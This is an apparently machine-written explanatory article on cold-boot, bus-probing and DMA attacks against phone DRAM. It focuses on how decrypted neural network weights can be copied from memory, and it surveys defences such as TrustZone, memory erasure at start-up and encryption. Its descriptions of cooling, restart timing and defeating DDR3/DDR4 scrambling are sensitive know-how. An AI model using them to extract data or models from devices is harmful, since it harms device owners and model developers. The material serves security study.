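# Physical attacks on device memory and the encryption of neural network models in DRAM

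## Where a running model sits in a phone's memory

Physical attacks on device memory are attempts to read the working memory of a phone, tablet or small computer by someone who has the device in hand. They predate neural networks on phones, and earlier attacks targeted data such as encryption keys, emails and photographs. Newer ones also target the networks themselves. Phone makers and app developers now ship networks that run entirely on the device, partly so that users' words and pictures need not be sent to a company's servers. But this means the company that paid to train a network gives its weights, the numbers learned in training, to everyone who installs the app. *ASGARD* (Moon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes this trade-off between the user's privacy and the model's secrecy.

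Whether someone holding the phone can read the model's weights depends on where the weights are at that moment and whether they are encrypted there.

A phone's main processor is a system-on-chip (SoC), a single chip that holds the general-purpose processor cores, a graphics processor and usually a neural processing unit (NPU), an accelerator built for neural network arithmetic. These processors share the same main memory, as *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) explains. This memory is DRAM, which sits in separate chips outside the SoC. DRAM stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks, so the hardware has to refresh, or rewrite, every bit many times a second. Each bit needs only a capacitor and a transistor, which makes DRAM dense and cheap. The SoC itself contains some SRAM, which is faster and needs no refreshing while it has power, but chip designers use it sparingly because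 it takes four to six transistors per bit.

The memory bus is the set of wires between the SoC and the DRAM. On a current flagship phone, it is 96 bits wide and carries up to 153.6 GB per second, according to *NORmal* (2026), a proposal for a new type of phone memory. The wires can be very short because many manufacturers mount the DRAM directly on top of the processor, an arrangement called package-on-package. Apple has long used this arrangement, although MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro* (2026) reported in July, from an unconfirmed image, that the company was moving to a different packaging. The processor and the memory are separate chips connected by a bus whether or not they are stacked.

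### From flash to the compute units and back

This section uses Llama-3-8B as an example, a language model with about eight billion weights, stored here at 8 bits each. Anyone can download it, so nobody needs to steal it, but a proprietary model of the same size would move through the phone in the same way.

While no app is using the model, its weights are a file in flash storage, which keeps its contents without power. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives a phone's flash capacity as 128 GB to 1 TB. Phones usually encrypt this storage. Google requires file-based encryption on all devices launched with Android 10 or later, according to Samsung Knox's *File-based encryption (FBE) and full-disk encryption (FDE)*. The preferred implementation in the Android Open Source Project's *9.9. Data Storage Encryption* builds on fscrypt, the Linux kernel's file encryption.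 Developers can also encrypt the model file separately, though most do not.

The phone's storage encryption stops protecting a model file when the file is read from flash. Some phones decrypt the data in transit with an inline crypto engine, a piece of hardware described in the Android Open Source Project's *Hardware-wrapped keys*, and others use software. Either way, the data ends up in DRAM as plaintext. A developer's own encryption lasts slightly longer, but the app has to remove it after loading the file because the network cannot compute with encrypted weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *TZ-LLM* that a model whose file is encrypted is still exposed in memory during inference, while it is producing output.

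A phone could run a model from flash instead of DRAM, but only slowly, because flash has much lower bandwidth than DRAM. *Lever* (2026), which describes a system for models too large for a phone's DRAM, puts typical flash bandwidth at 5 GB per second. Huang and colleagues put it at about 500 MB per second, compared with about 60 GB per second for DRAM. Systems that keep part of a model in flash still copy the weights they need into DRAM before using them.

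A running model is held in DRAM, which is normally unencrypted. On the test board that Wang and colleagues used, the weights of the 8-bit Llama-3-8B took up 8,137 MB. Activations, the network's intermediate results for one particular input, took another 266.5 MB. A further 64 MB went to the KV cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far so that the model does not have to reprocess the whole text each time it adds a word. These are large demands on a phone, since a typical flagship has 16 GB of DRAM and *NORmal* cites a measurement in which a single app could occupy at most 11 GB of that.

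The last stage is on the chip. The NPU works on tiles, which are pieces of a network layer small enough to fit in on-chip memory. The NPU in Qualcomm's Snapdragon chips has 8 MB of this memory, which it fills from DRAM at 40 to 60 GB per second, according to *T-MAN* (2025). Its matrix unit then loads tiles of weights and activations from the on-chip memory, as *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute with Mobile NPU on Smartphones* (2025) describes. The weights and activations are plaintext here too, because the arithmetic units need the actual values, but an attacker would have to get inside the SoC to read them.

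Eight megabytes is about a thousandth of the model. Older hardware had far less. The development board used in *Protecting Data on Smartphones and Tablets from Memory Attacks* (Colp, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) had 256 KB of general on-chip SRAM beside 1 GB of DRAM. The Llama weights would fill that SRAM more than thirty thousand times. Models need protection in DRAM because they don't fit on the chip. If the model did fit, the phone could decrypt it there once and leave it.

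Because the model does not fit in on-chip memory, the processor has to keep reading its weights from DRAM. A language model of this type uses nearly all of its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. At 60 GB per second, the memory bus can carry the full 8 GB about seven times a second at best, and it carries little else while the model is writing. A defence therefore has to protect the weights on the bus as well as in DRAM.

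Activations that do not fit on the chip go back to DRAM, as does the growing KV cache. Huang and colleagues report that the cache takes 56 KB per token for Qwen3-1.7B, a small model with under two billion weights. A prompt of 1,024 tokens therefore produces 56 MB, seven times what the Snapdragon NPU can hold. Their system also saves KV caches to flash so that the phone need not process the same document twice. Storage encryption would protect a cache saved as an ordinary file, but until it is saved, the cache is as readable as everything else in DRAM.

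### Stored data and data in use

Storage encryption protects data at rest, but not data in use, such as a model loaded into a phone's memory. People may wrongly assume that an "encrypted phone" protects both.

According to the threat model in the Linux kernel documentation's *Filesystem-level encryption (fscrypt)*, fscrypt with a strong key keeps file contents confidential from an attacker who obtains the contents of the storage device once, offline. After the system loads the key, only the operating system's ordinary access rules prevent other users from reading the plaintext. Fragments of decrypted contents may be recoverable even after the key is removed, because the kernel by default frees the memory that held them without wiping it.

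The gap matters less on a laptop, since people shut laptops down or let them hibernate. Colp and colleagues observed in 2015 that this hardly ever happens with phones. A phone with its screen off is only asleep, so its DRAM is still refreshed and keeps its contents, and a PIN on the lock screen does not change what is stored there.

Since Android 11, phones with suitable hardware can use hardware-wrapped keys, which are storage keys whose raw form is available only to dedicated hardware. The Android Open Source Project lists cold-boot attacks among the reasons for the feature. It prevents someone who reads DRAM from finding the key to the file contents, but it doesn't protect files that the phone has already decrypted, including a loaded model.

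### TrustZone controls access and does not encrypt

The obvious candidate for protecting data in use is TrustZone, Arm's widely used trusted execution environment (TEE). A TEE is a part of the processor system isolated from the ordinary operating system. TrustZone divides a device into a normal world, which runs Android and all its apps, and a secure world, which runs a small trusted operating system and a few trusted programs that typically manage things like keys. Each processor core runs in one world at a time and can switch only through a security monitor, the most privileged code on the device.

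Memory is divided in the same way. A controller on the path to DRAM marks up to eight contiguous regions as secure and blocks any request for them that comes from the normal world. It applies the same rule to peripherals that use direct memory access (DMA), which lets them read or write memory without using the processor cores. The controller blocks requests for secure regions even from malware that has taken over all of Android.

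The controller protects a secure region only by refusing requests. It does not change the data, so the DRAM chip stores a weight there as the same pattern of charges as in an ordinary region. Someone who reads the chip or the wires without going through the controller makes no request for it to refuse. ARM (2009), in its white paper *Building a Secure System using TrustZone Technology*, accurately calls the separation "logical". Yiu (2023), in *An introduction to physical security for microcontroller devices*, tells developers of embedded systems that TrustZone cannot address several forms of attack.

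Two recent systems protect models from hostile software, and their designers openly accept this limit. Wang and colleagues run a language model inside the secure world. They leave out physical attacks on memory because TrustZone "does not enforce memory encryption", and they expect future hardware to deal with the problem. Moon and colleagues isolate the model in a protected virtual machine and exclude attackers who can tamper with the accelerator or its bus.

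Secure memory is also small, and Moon and colleagues cite a typical size of 10 to 32 MB. Manufacturers keep it small because they usually fix its size when the device starts, and no other app can then use the memory reserved for the secure world. An 8 GB model does not fit without special arrangements.

### The attacker who holds the device

ARM's white paper sorts attacks into three classes. A "hack attack" uses only software, such as malware. A "shack attack" is a low-budget hardware attack with equipment from an electronics shop (the name comes from Radio Shack). The attacker has the device and can probe its pins and buses, but cannot get inside the chip packages. A "lab attack" uses electron microscopes and similar equipment on the silicon itself.

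Attacks on DRAM are mostly shack attacks. Colp and colleagues distinguish the following kinds, and they differ in what the attacker gets:

- A cold-boot attack reads what remains in memory after an abrupt restart or loss of power. It relies on remanence, the survival of memory contents for a time after power is cut, and it yields a snapshot of one moment. Package-on-package makes it impractical to move a phone's memory chips to another machine, which leaves the variants that restart the phone itself.
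- Bus probing observes the signals between the SoC and the DRAM. It yields a stream, including the order in which the processor touches different addresses. That order can give away secrets even when the data does not, and a cold-boot snapshot does not contain it.
- A DMA attack misuses a peripheral's ability to read memory directly. It works on a locked phone, provided the phone has power.

TrustZone helps against DMA attacks because its controller can refuse a peripheral's request to access a secure region. An IOMMU, which limits the addresses each peripheral can access, also helps. However, some mobile devices had no IOMMU in 2015, and an IOMMU cannot distinguish a genuine peripheral from one impersonating it. Neither mechanism protects against cold-boot attacks or bus probing. The remaining defence against those is to ensure that any data in DRAM is useless to an attacker who reads it.

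Malware is usually out of scope because it can reach a phone from anywhere in the world and needs different remedies. Laboratory attacks are usually excluded too. Colp and colleagues set them aside because the equipment is specialised and the work can take a skilled person several months. ARM advises making such attacks uneconomical by giving every device its own secrets, so that breaking one phone reveals nothing about the next. This advice suits keys better than models, because every phone that runs a given app normally holds the same weights and a laboratory needs to extract them only once.

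### What the model's owner and the user stand to lose

Wang and colleagues note that a model can cost a company millions of dollars to develop and that a leak would hand it to competitors. The weights can also reveal something about the training data, which Moon and colleagues count as a privacy harm to the people in that data. A copy of the weights makes adversarial attacks easier too. In these attacks, someone alters an input slightly so that the network gets it wrong. An attacker with the weights can calculate which small changes will affect the output, rather than finding them by trial and error. This matters most for networks that make security decisions, such as those that recognise faces.

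An attack on DRAM could expose the user's inputs to the model. Chat histories, retrieved personal documents and instructions to an assistant pass through DRAM as prompts, and the activations and KV cache derive from them. Wang and colleagues protect the activations and KV cache because these intermediate results may also help someone steal the model.

The phone's user and the model's owner face different attackers. A thief, or someone who finds a lost phone, may want the user's data, but the phone is usually locked. The model's owner has to guard against the user, because a customer who wants the weights can buy the phone, knows the PIN and has unlimited time. Sentry, the defence by Colp and colleagues, encrypts memory only while the screen is locked. This is reasonable for user data, because anyone with an unlocked phone can open the email app and read the messages. But no app displays a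 model's weights, so their protection has to hold while the phone is unlocked and the network is running.

Because weights stay the same from one run to the next, their owner can encrypt them once, before the phone receives them. Activations are new for every input, so the phone itself has to encrypt them each time they leave the chip.

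## Cold-boot attacks: how memory keeps its contents without power

When DRAM loses power, its contents fade over a period that can be shorter than a second or longer than a minute. If power returns in time, whatever software runs next can read what is left. A cold-boot attack exploits this remanence. On a phone with a language model loaded, the remaining contents would include the model's weights in decrypted form.

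Engineers have known since the 1970s that DRAM cells keep their contents for a while after losing power, and for longer when cold. Few people treated this as a security problem until 2008, when Halderman, Schoen and colleagues published *Lest We Remember*. Most later work builds on that paper's measurements.

### Leakage, refresh and the ground state

Without refreshing, a DRAM cell's capacitor loses charge until the cell reaches its ground state, which is 0 for some cells and 1 for others, depending on how the manufacturer wired them. In one computer that Halderman and colleagues examined, blocks of cells with ground state 0 alternated with blocks with ground state 1, so a picture held in memory decayed into horizontal bars.

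Manufacturers specify how long a cell may go between refreshes, usually some milliseconds. They set this limit far below the time nearly every cell can hold its bit, because a computer with billions of cells can't tolerate even rare errors. Memory remains readable after a power cut only because of this margin.

Cooling a DRAM chip by some tens of degrees can extend the time it keeps its contents without power from seconds to minutes, because the leakage current in a capacitor grows exponentially with temperature, as Bauer, Gruhn and Freiling (2016) point out in *Lest we forget*.

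Two probabilities describe the damage after a given time without power. Let p₁₀ be the probability that a stored 1 reads back as 0, and p₀₁ the probability that a stored 0 reads back as 1. In a block whose ground state is 0, p₁₀ starts near zero and approaches 1 as the charge drains away. But p₀₁ stays tiny, because cells storing 0 are already in the state they decay to. Halderman and colleagues measured it at less than 0.1%. In a block whose ground state is 1, p₀₁ approaches 1 and p₁₀ stays tiny.

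For data with equal numbers of ones and zeros, the share of wrong bits is (p₁₀ + p₀₁)/2. It levels off at about 50%, when the memory has decayed completely and none of the data is left, because half the bits match the ground state by chance.

An attacker can also use the imbalance to judge which bits are reliable. If 1% of the bits in a block with ground state 0 are wrong, p₁₀ is about 2%. A bit that reads as 1 is almost certainly correct, while a bit that reads as 0 has about a 2% chance of having been a 1.

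### How long computers kept their data

Halderman and colleagues tested six computers made between 1999 and 2007. They filled parts of the memory with a random-looking pattern, cut the power for varying times and counted the bits that had changed. At normal operating temperatures, between 25.5 and 44.1 °C, decay began slowly, sped up and then slowed again. The memory took from about 2.5 seconds to more than a minute to lose everything, depending on the machine. Newer machines tended to lose their data sooner, possibly because denser chips have smaller cells that hold less charge.

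They then cooled the memory of four of the machines to about −50 °C before cutting the power:

| Computer | Seconds without power | Wrong bits, not cooled | Wrong bits at −50 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (1999) | 60 | 41% | none |
| A (1999) | 300 | 50% | 0.000095% |
| B (2001) | 360 | 50% | none |
| B (2001) | 600 | 50% | 0.000036% |
| C (2003) | 120 | 41% | 0.00105% |
| C (2003) | 360 | 42% | 0.00144% |
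| D (2006) | 40 | 50% | 0.025% |
| D (2006) | 80 | 50% | 0.18% |

In all of these cooled tests, more than 99.8% of the bits stayed correct in memory that would have been completely blank at room temperature. After an hour in liquid nitrogen, for example, memory from computer A had about 14,000 wrong bits in a 1 MB region.

The attack came in three forms. In the mildest, the attacker restarts the machine normally, which never interrupts refresh but lets the operating system wipe its secrets first. In the second, the attacker cuts the power briefly, which prevents that wipe but lets some of the data decay. In the third, the attacker moves the memory modules to another computer, which also prevents the original machine from clearing them when it starts up again. Cooling matters most in this form because the move takes time.

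The researchers targeted disk encryption keys. They cut power to a laptop with 2 GB of memory for less than a second, without cooling the memory, and recovered the keys of Microsoft's BitLocker without any bit errors, then decrypted the disk. They also defeated Apple's FileVault and three open-source products.

One wrong bit makes an encryption key useless, but an attacker can often repair a damaged key from the key schedule, a longer table that encryption software calculates from the key. To save time, the software usually keeps this table in memory while the disk is in use. Every entry follows from the key by fixed rules, so the table holds the same information several times over, and the intact entries can be used to work out the damaged ones. In DES, an old cipher, each bit of the key appears in about 14 of the 16 parts of the schedule. Even with a quarter of the schedule's bits wrong,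 the chance of reconstructing the whole key was above 98%. For AES, the current standard, with 128-bit keys, reconstruction took a fraction of a second when 7% of the bits had decayed. At 15%, it succeeded within 30 seconds for about half of the keys.

The weights of a neural network have no such table. If a bit of a weight flips, nothing else in memory records the weight's original value, so DeepFreeze, a later cold-boot attack on a neural network, could not correct errors this way. However, a network may still work with a few slightly wrong weights, whereas a key must be exactly right.

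### The Galaxy Nexus

Nobody had published a cold-boot attack on a phone before Müller and Spreitzenbarth described one in *FROST* (2013). Their target was Samsung's Galaxy Nexus, the first phone with Android 4.0 and so the first with Android's disk encryption. They filled pages of memory with ones, interrupted the power by removing the battery, and counted the zeros that they found afterwards:

| Phone temperature | Under 0.5 s | 0.5–1 s | 1–2 s | 3–4 s | 5–6 s |
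|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–10 °C | 0% | 0% | 5% | 25% | 73% |
| 10–15 °C | 0% | 2% | 8% | 55% | 76% |
| 15–20 °C | 0% | 1% | 13% | 61% | 77% |
| 20–25 °C | 0% | 1% | 50% | 73% | 84% |
| 25–30 °C | 0% | 6% | 49% | 83% | 87% |

They timed the interruptions by hand, so the small inconsistencies between rows mean little. The most important result is in the first column, where an interruption of less than half a second corrupted at most one bit in a page of 32,768, even at the phone's normal operating temperature of 25 to 30 °C.

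These percentages are not comparable with those for the computers, because this test used pages full of ones, the worst case for cells that mostly decay to 0. The highest possible error rate was 87.5%, rather than 50%. It fell short of 100% because a quarter of the bits in half of each page had a ground state of 1. An error rate of 49% therefore means that about 56% of the vulnerable bits had decayed. With ordinary mixed data, the error rate would have been about 28%.

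Müller and Spreitzenbarth concluded that the phone's memory lost its contents faster than the memory of the computers in the 2008 study. They could not compensate by cooling the phone below freezing, because that would have endangered the screen and battery.

To see what an attacker would get, Müller and Spreitzenbarth used a Galaxy Nexus as an everyday phone for a week, then took a photo and made a call just before the attack. Their copy of the memory had almost no errors. It contained the whole WhatsApp chat history, recent emails, the address book, calendar entries and the name and password for their department's Wi-Fi, which nobody had typed in for days. The new photo was there in full resolution, but older ones survived only as thumbnails. Some of these older photos had come from another phone through a file-sharing service that synchronised in the background. The researchers did not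 find the list of recent calls or any location coordinates, though they suspected that both were in memory in a form they had not recognised.

How much else they could reach depended on the bootloader, the software that runs when a phone starts and controls which operating system can load. A locked bootloader loads only approved systems. Anyone holding a Galaxy Nexus could unlock its bootloader, but on most units this erased the user's storage, though not the DRAM.

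If the bootloader was locked, the researchers lost every file in storage but could still recover everything in memory, including the disk encryption key, which no longer had anything to decrypt. If the bootloader was already unlocked, they could use the key to decrypt the entire user partition. Müller and Spreitzenbarth thought that few owners had unlocked their bootloaders, although some other models, including Samsung's Galaxy S II, shipped with them unlocked.

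This trade is better for someone who wants a neural network than for someone who wants photographs. Erasing the storage destroys the model file, encrypted or not, but a copy that an app has loaded into DRAM survives. A customer who bought the phone to copy the model also loses nothing of value when the phone wipes itself.

### Restarts that lose almost nothing

FROST started a complete Linux system on the phone to read its memory, and this overwrote some of the contents, including the old system's list of running programs and its records of which memory belonged to which program. Photographs are easy to recognise without these records, but an app's heap, or several gigabytes of weights scattered over physical memory, is harder to reassemble.

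*A flexible framework for mobile device forensics based on cold boot attacks* (Huber, Taubmann and colleagues, 2016) describes a reading program of at most 3 KB. The program was loaded into a region where the old system had kept only its own unchanging code, so all of that system's records survived. On a Samsung Galaxy S4, the researchers compared the memory they recovered with a copy taken from the running phone just before the attack. The recovered memory listed 225 running tasks and the earlier copy listed 230. The five extra tasks came from the tool that made the earlier copy. The memory maps of the programs they checked matched exactly.

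They also measured decay, at about 20 °C, by placing 10,000 known bytes in memory and counting those that came through intact. Over 25 runs the results were:

| How the phone lost power | Fewest intact | Most intact | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery out for about a second | 26 | 9,521 | 3,379 |
| Battery out as briefly as possible | 9,983 | 9,998 | 9,991 |
| Hardware reset, battery left in | 9,998 | 10,000 | 9,999 |

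The small difference between the last two rows mattered. Nine damaged bytes in 10,000 made the old system's records difficult to analyze, because the records refer to one another by address and a single wrong bit can make an address point to the wrong place. After a hardware reset, most copies were perfect, and the analysis always succeeded in those cases.

A reset of this kind hardly relies on remanence, because the memory goes without refresh so briefly that temperature, cell size and the attacker's dexterity matter little. This makes it less likely that denser memory chips will end the attack on phones by losing their contents faster.

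Huber and colleagues needed about 42 hours to copy the 2 GB of memory in a Nexus 5 over the phone's serial connection, a simple link intended for maintenance. At that pace, the 8 GB of weights in the Llama example would take about a week. FROST copied 700 MB over USB in a little over three minutes, so the serial connection, not the memory, limited the speed. The researchers found no further decay over the 42 hours, because the phone's hardware resumes refreshing the memory as soon as power returns.

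In a test with a prepared user session, they recovered a text message, an earlier draft of it, and the name and password of an email account. They did not test whether a restart exposes memory that TrustZone had reserved for the secure world, though they suggested using their framework to find out. This gap is important for models that run inside the secure world, because the controller that blocks access to secure memory must be set up again each time the phone starts. Whether old contents are readable before then depends on the phone's start-up software.

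### Memory that nobody can unplug

Desktop computers have memory modules in sockets, so an attacker can move them in seconds. In a package-on-package phone, the attacker would have to melt the solder between the DRAM and the processor, at well over 200 °C, with the power off. Heat makes the charge in the memory leak faster, so it would be gone long before the chip came loose.

Not all phones stack their memory. Samsung does so only in its premium models, according to *Forensic recovery via chip transplantation in Samsung smartphones* (2025). In its mid-range and cheaper phones, the memory is a separate package, but it is still soldered to the circuit board. Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues (2017), in *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, thought that a determined attacker could remove soldered chips from a compact laptop, but their experiments used modules in sockets.

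Stacking does not prevent a restart, because the attacker leaves the memory in place and has the phone's own processor read it. The Raspberry Pi B+, a cheap single-board computer, has its memory stacked in the same way. Won and Bhasin could not separate its two chips either, yet they reported that as little as 0.00027% of the data decayed, far less than in earlier work. At that rate, about 180,000 of the 65 billion bits in the Llama weights would be wrong, or about one damaged weight in 45,000.

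An attacker who moves a memory module to another computer chooses the software that reads it. With the stacked design, the memory cannot leave the phone, so the attacker has to get past the manufacturer's start-up software. The manufacturer can make that software erase the memory before anything else runs.

### Why scrambled memory is still readable

In *On the Practicability of Cold Boot Attacks*, Gruhn and Müller (2013) tried to repeat the 2008 results on newer computers. They confirmed the attack on the first two generations of DDR memory, the standard type in PCs, but the data they read back from the third, DDR3, looked random.

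The cause was scrambling, which Intel had introduced to avoid current spikes and radio interference. These occur when long runs of identical bits make many wires switch at once. The memory controller combines the data with a stream of random-looking bits before sending it to DRAM. It uses exclusive or (XOR), which flips a data bit wherever the stream has a 1. If P is the data and K the stream, the memory holds P ⊕ K. The controller recovers P by applying K again, which flips the same bits back.

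A stream cipher, a common kind of encryption, combines data with a stream in this way. Intel came to present scrambling partly as a security feature, and one of its datasheets lists a purpose of the scrambler as "to encrypt/protect the contents of memory". But a stream cipher is secure only if someone who learns part of its stream can't work out the rest. Intel's scramblers used a linear-feedback shift register, a simple circuit whose output follows a short, regular rule. This is good enough to prevent current spikes, but not to keep data secure.

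Bauer and colleagues studied the DDR3 version on several Intel computers. Some computers used the same stream after every start, so reading the memory on the same machine automatically removed the scrambling. Others chose a new stream each time, so an attacker got P ⊕ K ⊕ K′, the data XORed with two different streams. But the combination of the two streams repeated every 64 bytes, so anyone who knew what 64 bytes of the original memory had contained could unscramble everything that had passed through that memory channel. For a computer with two channels, 128 known bytes were enough, and the researchers reduced this to 50 by using regularities within the stream. Known bytes are easy to find because large parts of any computer's memory contain only zeros, and XORing the combined stream with zeros reveals the stream.

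Intel improved its memory scrambler for DDR4. On Skylake processors, Yitbarek and colleagues found 4,096 different 64-byte scrambling keys for each memory channel, up from 16 with DDR3, and the shortcut that Bauer and colleagues used no longer worked. But each key had internal regularities that made it identifiable wherever it scrambled a block of zeros. The researchers could recover all the keys from less than 16 MB of memory contents, even on a heavily loaded machine. They then extracted the key of an encrypted disk from scrambled DDR4 memory. Searching 8 GB took an eight-core computer just over 21 hours.

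They proposed replacing the scrambler with a real cipher, which they calculated would be fast enough to add no delay when reading memory.

Both studies concern Intel PCs. A phone's memory controller may scramble data differently or not at all. A manufacturer that wants to claim scrambling as protection would have to show that the stream is unpredictable. Random-looking memory contents are not evidence of this, since the contents looked random on the DDR3 computers too.

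### Retention in newer memory

The scrambling studies also measured how quickly newer modules lose data. Bauer and colleagues could not get a usable image from DDR3 memory at about 30 °C after power interruptions of two to five seconds. At about −30 °C, the data decayed completely after about ten seconds, whereas data in the DDR2 memory of a few years earlier had lasted for minutes in the cold. Yitbarek and colleagues tested five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules. At operating temperature, a significant fraction of the data was gone within three seconds. At about −25 °C, the modules kept 90 to 99% of it during the roughly five seconds needed to move them to another machine. One of the DDR3 modules lost data faster than the DDR4 ones, so a newer generation does not always mean shorter retention.

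The most recent figures come from the firmware company 3mdeb, which tested DDR4 and DDR5 modules in laptops and desktop computers. *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025) reports that the data in many of them had decayed almost completely by the first measurement. In *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025), the company says that at room temperature an attacker is unlikely to extract anything useful from most modules ten seconds after shutdown, though some hold their data for longer.

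No comparable measurements seem to be public for LPDDR5, the low-power DRAM in current phones. Guessing from PC memory is risky because LPDDR5 could keep its contents for a shorter or longer time. Smaller cells hold less charge, which tends to shorten retention. But Halderman and colleagues expected that manufacturers might lengthen retention so that memory needs less energy for refreshing, and saving energy matters more in a phone than in a desktop computer. Yitbarek and colleagues expected cold-boot attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future, because manufacturers cannot shrink the capacitors much further without making the memory unreliable or refreshing it much more often.

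The missing figures would show how long an attacker has after removing the power. For phones they matter less than they might seem to, because the most successful phone attack left the power connected. Whether that attack works today depends mainly on what the phone does when it restarts.

### What manufacturers have done about restarts

A locked bootloader makes the attack harder because the attacker needs software that the phone will run. In the attacks published in 2013 and 2016, the lock protected the files in storage but not the contents of memory. Huber and colleagues found that unlocking the bootloader normally erased the user's data but left DRAM intact. A flaw in the bootloader can also let an attacker bypass the lock.

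PC manufacturers began erasing memory at start-up after 2008, but the security company F-Secure later found that someone could tamper with the firmware settings on many PCs to skip the erasure, according to a press report carried by MacSurfer. Even when erasure works, it doesn't protect a PC from an attacker who removes the memory modules. Attackers can't do this on a phone with stacked memory, so erasure should protect these phones better than it protects PCs.

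Google introduced it on its Pixel phones in April 2024, in response to attacks that were already happening. Google's *Pixel Update Bulletin* (2024), dated 2 April, lists CVE-2024-29745, a high-severity bootloader flaw that could disclose information, and notes indications of "limited, targeted exploitation". Two days later the flaw was on the US cybersecurity agency CISA's list of vulnerabilities known to be exploited, according to GCVE's *CVE-2024-29745* (2024). Google gave no further details, according to SecurityWeek (2024).

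GrapheneOS (2024), the project that had reported the flaw, develops a security-focused version of Android for Pixel phones. It wrote that forensic companies were restarting locked phones into fastboot mode, a start-up mode for installing system software over USB, then exploiting weaknesses in that mode and copying the memory. They targeted phones in the "After First Unlock" state, meaning that the owner had entered the PIN at least once since the phone was switched on, so storage keys and decrypted data were in memory.

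In January 2024, GrapheneOS suggested that the firmware overwrite memory with zeros. Pixels now do this when they enter fastboot mode, and they turn on the USB connection only after they finish. GrapheneOS later said that the change implemented part of its proposal and had stopped two commercial tools from accessing phones in the After First Unlock state. In April 2024, it knew of no other Android device with the same protection, and it stressed that the weaknesses were not unique to Pixels.

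The account of what forensic companies did relies on the word of GrapheneOS, which has an interest in the matter because it promotes its own defences against such tools. However, Google confirmed in its bulletin that the flaw existed and that someone was probably using it. The episode is also the best public evidence that memory in recent phones keeps its contents through a restart, since otherwise those companies would have had nothing to copy and Google would have had no reason to erase the memory.

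The firmware has to erase the memory. GrapheneOS also overwrites memory whenever a program releases it, so an orderly restart clears the data of every program that was running. But the GrapheneOS project explains that someone who has opened the phone can cause a fault that makes it crash and restart before the operating system can overwrite the memory.

Automatic restarts limit how long a seized phone stays vulnerable. GrapheneOS starts a timer when the owner locks the phone and restarts it if nobody unlocks it before the time runs out. The default is 18 hours, and the owner can choose anything from 10 minutes to 72 hours. After the restart, the storage keys are no longer in memory, just as if the attacker had found the phone switched off. Apple and Google have added a similar feature that restarts iPhones and Android phones after they have been locked for about three days.

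This protects the user's data but does almost nothing to protect the model, because a customer who wants the weights can load the model again. Overwriting memory at start-up helps against that customer, as long as it happens on every kind of restart and the customer cannot replace the firmware that does it.

Another defence keeps the most sensitive data out of DRAM. By 2013, researchers had built systems that held disk encryption keys only in the processor's registers, which store the values it is working on. Müller and Spreitzenbarth pointed out that such systems protect only keys, and wrote that protecting everything in memory was assumed to be infeasible. A model is far too large for registers, but it can stay encrypted in DRAM while the chip holds only the key and the piece in use. However, *SRAM Has No Chill* shows that on-chip SRAM can also be vulnerable to physical attack.

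## What a copied memory image reveals about a neural network

A copy of a phone's memory made while an app is running a neural network contains the network's weights in usable form. This is true even when the developer encrypted the model file, because the app has to decrypt the file before running the network. *SoK* (Nayan, Guo and colleagues, 2024), a review of ways to steal models from devices, describes this for Samsung's Knox, which encrypts model files with AES.

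Encrypting the model file still stops people who only download and unpack the app. Nayan and colleagues consider it highly effective against large-scale theft, because an attacker must first get each app to load its model.

### How many apps encrypt their models, and how much it helps

*Mind Your Weight(s)* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2020) examined 46,753 Android apps from Google Play and two Chinese app stores and found machine-learning models in 1,468 of them. Of these apps, 602 (41%) left their models unencrypted. On Google Play, 26% of apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% in the larger of the two Chinese stores. An app can contain several models, and 4,254 of the 6,522 individual models had no protection. That is 65%, although the paper gives 77%.

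The researchers then ran some of the apps with encrypted models on their own phones and used software to search memory for the decrypted models. They selected 82 apps but could get only 29 to use their models, partly because many loan and banking apps required a local bank account or phone number. They extracted models from 18 of the 29, or 62%. The paper gives this figure as 66%, and its abstract presents it as a share of all apps that protect their models. The experiment tested only those 29 apps, so it doesn't show whether models could be extracted from the other 53.

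Sun and colleagues attribute the 11 failures to the limits of their tool, which they had deliberately kept simple, so the failures are not evidence of better protection. One loan app had encrypted its models twice, but the researchers still found the models in plaintext. Of the 15 extracted models the paper lists, 12 were still intact when the app had finished using them and was releasing the memory.

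Because apps often license the same models from a few suppliers, the 18 successful extractions affected 347 apps. One model, which checks that a camera is pointed at a live person and not a photograph, was in 81 apps. Sun and colleagues contacted 12 companies about the findings and heard back from five. One of the five said it was waiting for hardware that could encrypt its models securely.

The study confirmed that DRAM holds the plaintext, although it did not involve reading the DRAM physically. Later work has not overturned this. SafetyCore is an Android component from Google that classifies images on the phone. *Breaking SafetyCore* (2025) describes how researchers obtained its model from stored files without running it, and explains that encrypting the files would not have been enough. Extraction from memory is laborious, though. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026),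 a review of attacks and defences, methods that work on a test device often fail on real apps.

### A cold-boot attack on a neural network

The main published cold-boot result on a neural network is *DeepFreeze* (Won, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2021), which attacked a Raspberry Pi B+ that was feeding an Intel Neural Compute Stick 2, a USB accelerator for neural networks. The stick does the arithmetic, but Intel's OpenVINO software first reads the model files on the Pi, decrypts them if necessary and passes the network to the stick. The attack therefore targeted the Pi's memory, and OpenVINO's support for encrypted models made no difference.

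The attack was tested on six small networks that sort the pictures in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of tiny colour images, into ten categories. In 100 trials per network, it recovered the architecture (the layers and how they connect) every time. OpenVINO describes the architecture in structured text, so errors in the copied description are as easy to correct as spelling mistakes. About 0.04% of the recovered weights were wrong.

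Won and colleagues measured each copy's relative loss of accuracy, (A − A′)/A, where A is the accuracy of the original network and A′ that of the copy. The loss was at most 0.005, so if the original classified 80% of images correctly, the copy would classify at least 79.6% correctly. Some copies were slightly more accurate than the original.

This depended on keeping the memory cold. At −30 °C, about 99.96% of the data survived, compared with 99% at −20 °C and 62% at −10 °C. Making several copies and taking the majority value for each bit hardly helped, because the errors tended to recur in the same places.

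Won and colleagues reported the attack to Intel in March 2021. Intel recommended secure hardware enclaves, a form of TEE, but the researchers noted that cheap host computers do not always have them. An enclave would also have to encrypt the memory, which TrustZone does not do. The researchers suggested erasing the memory at start-up as another defence.

### Why some errors matter more than others

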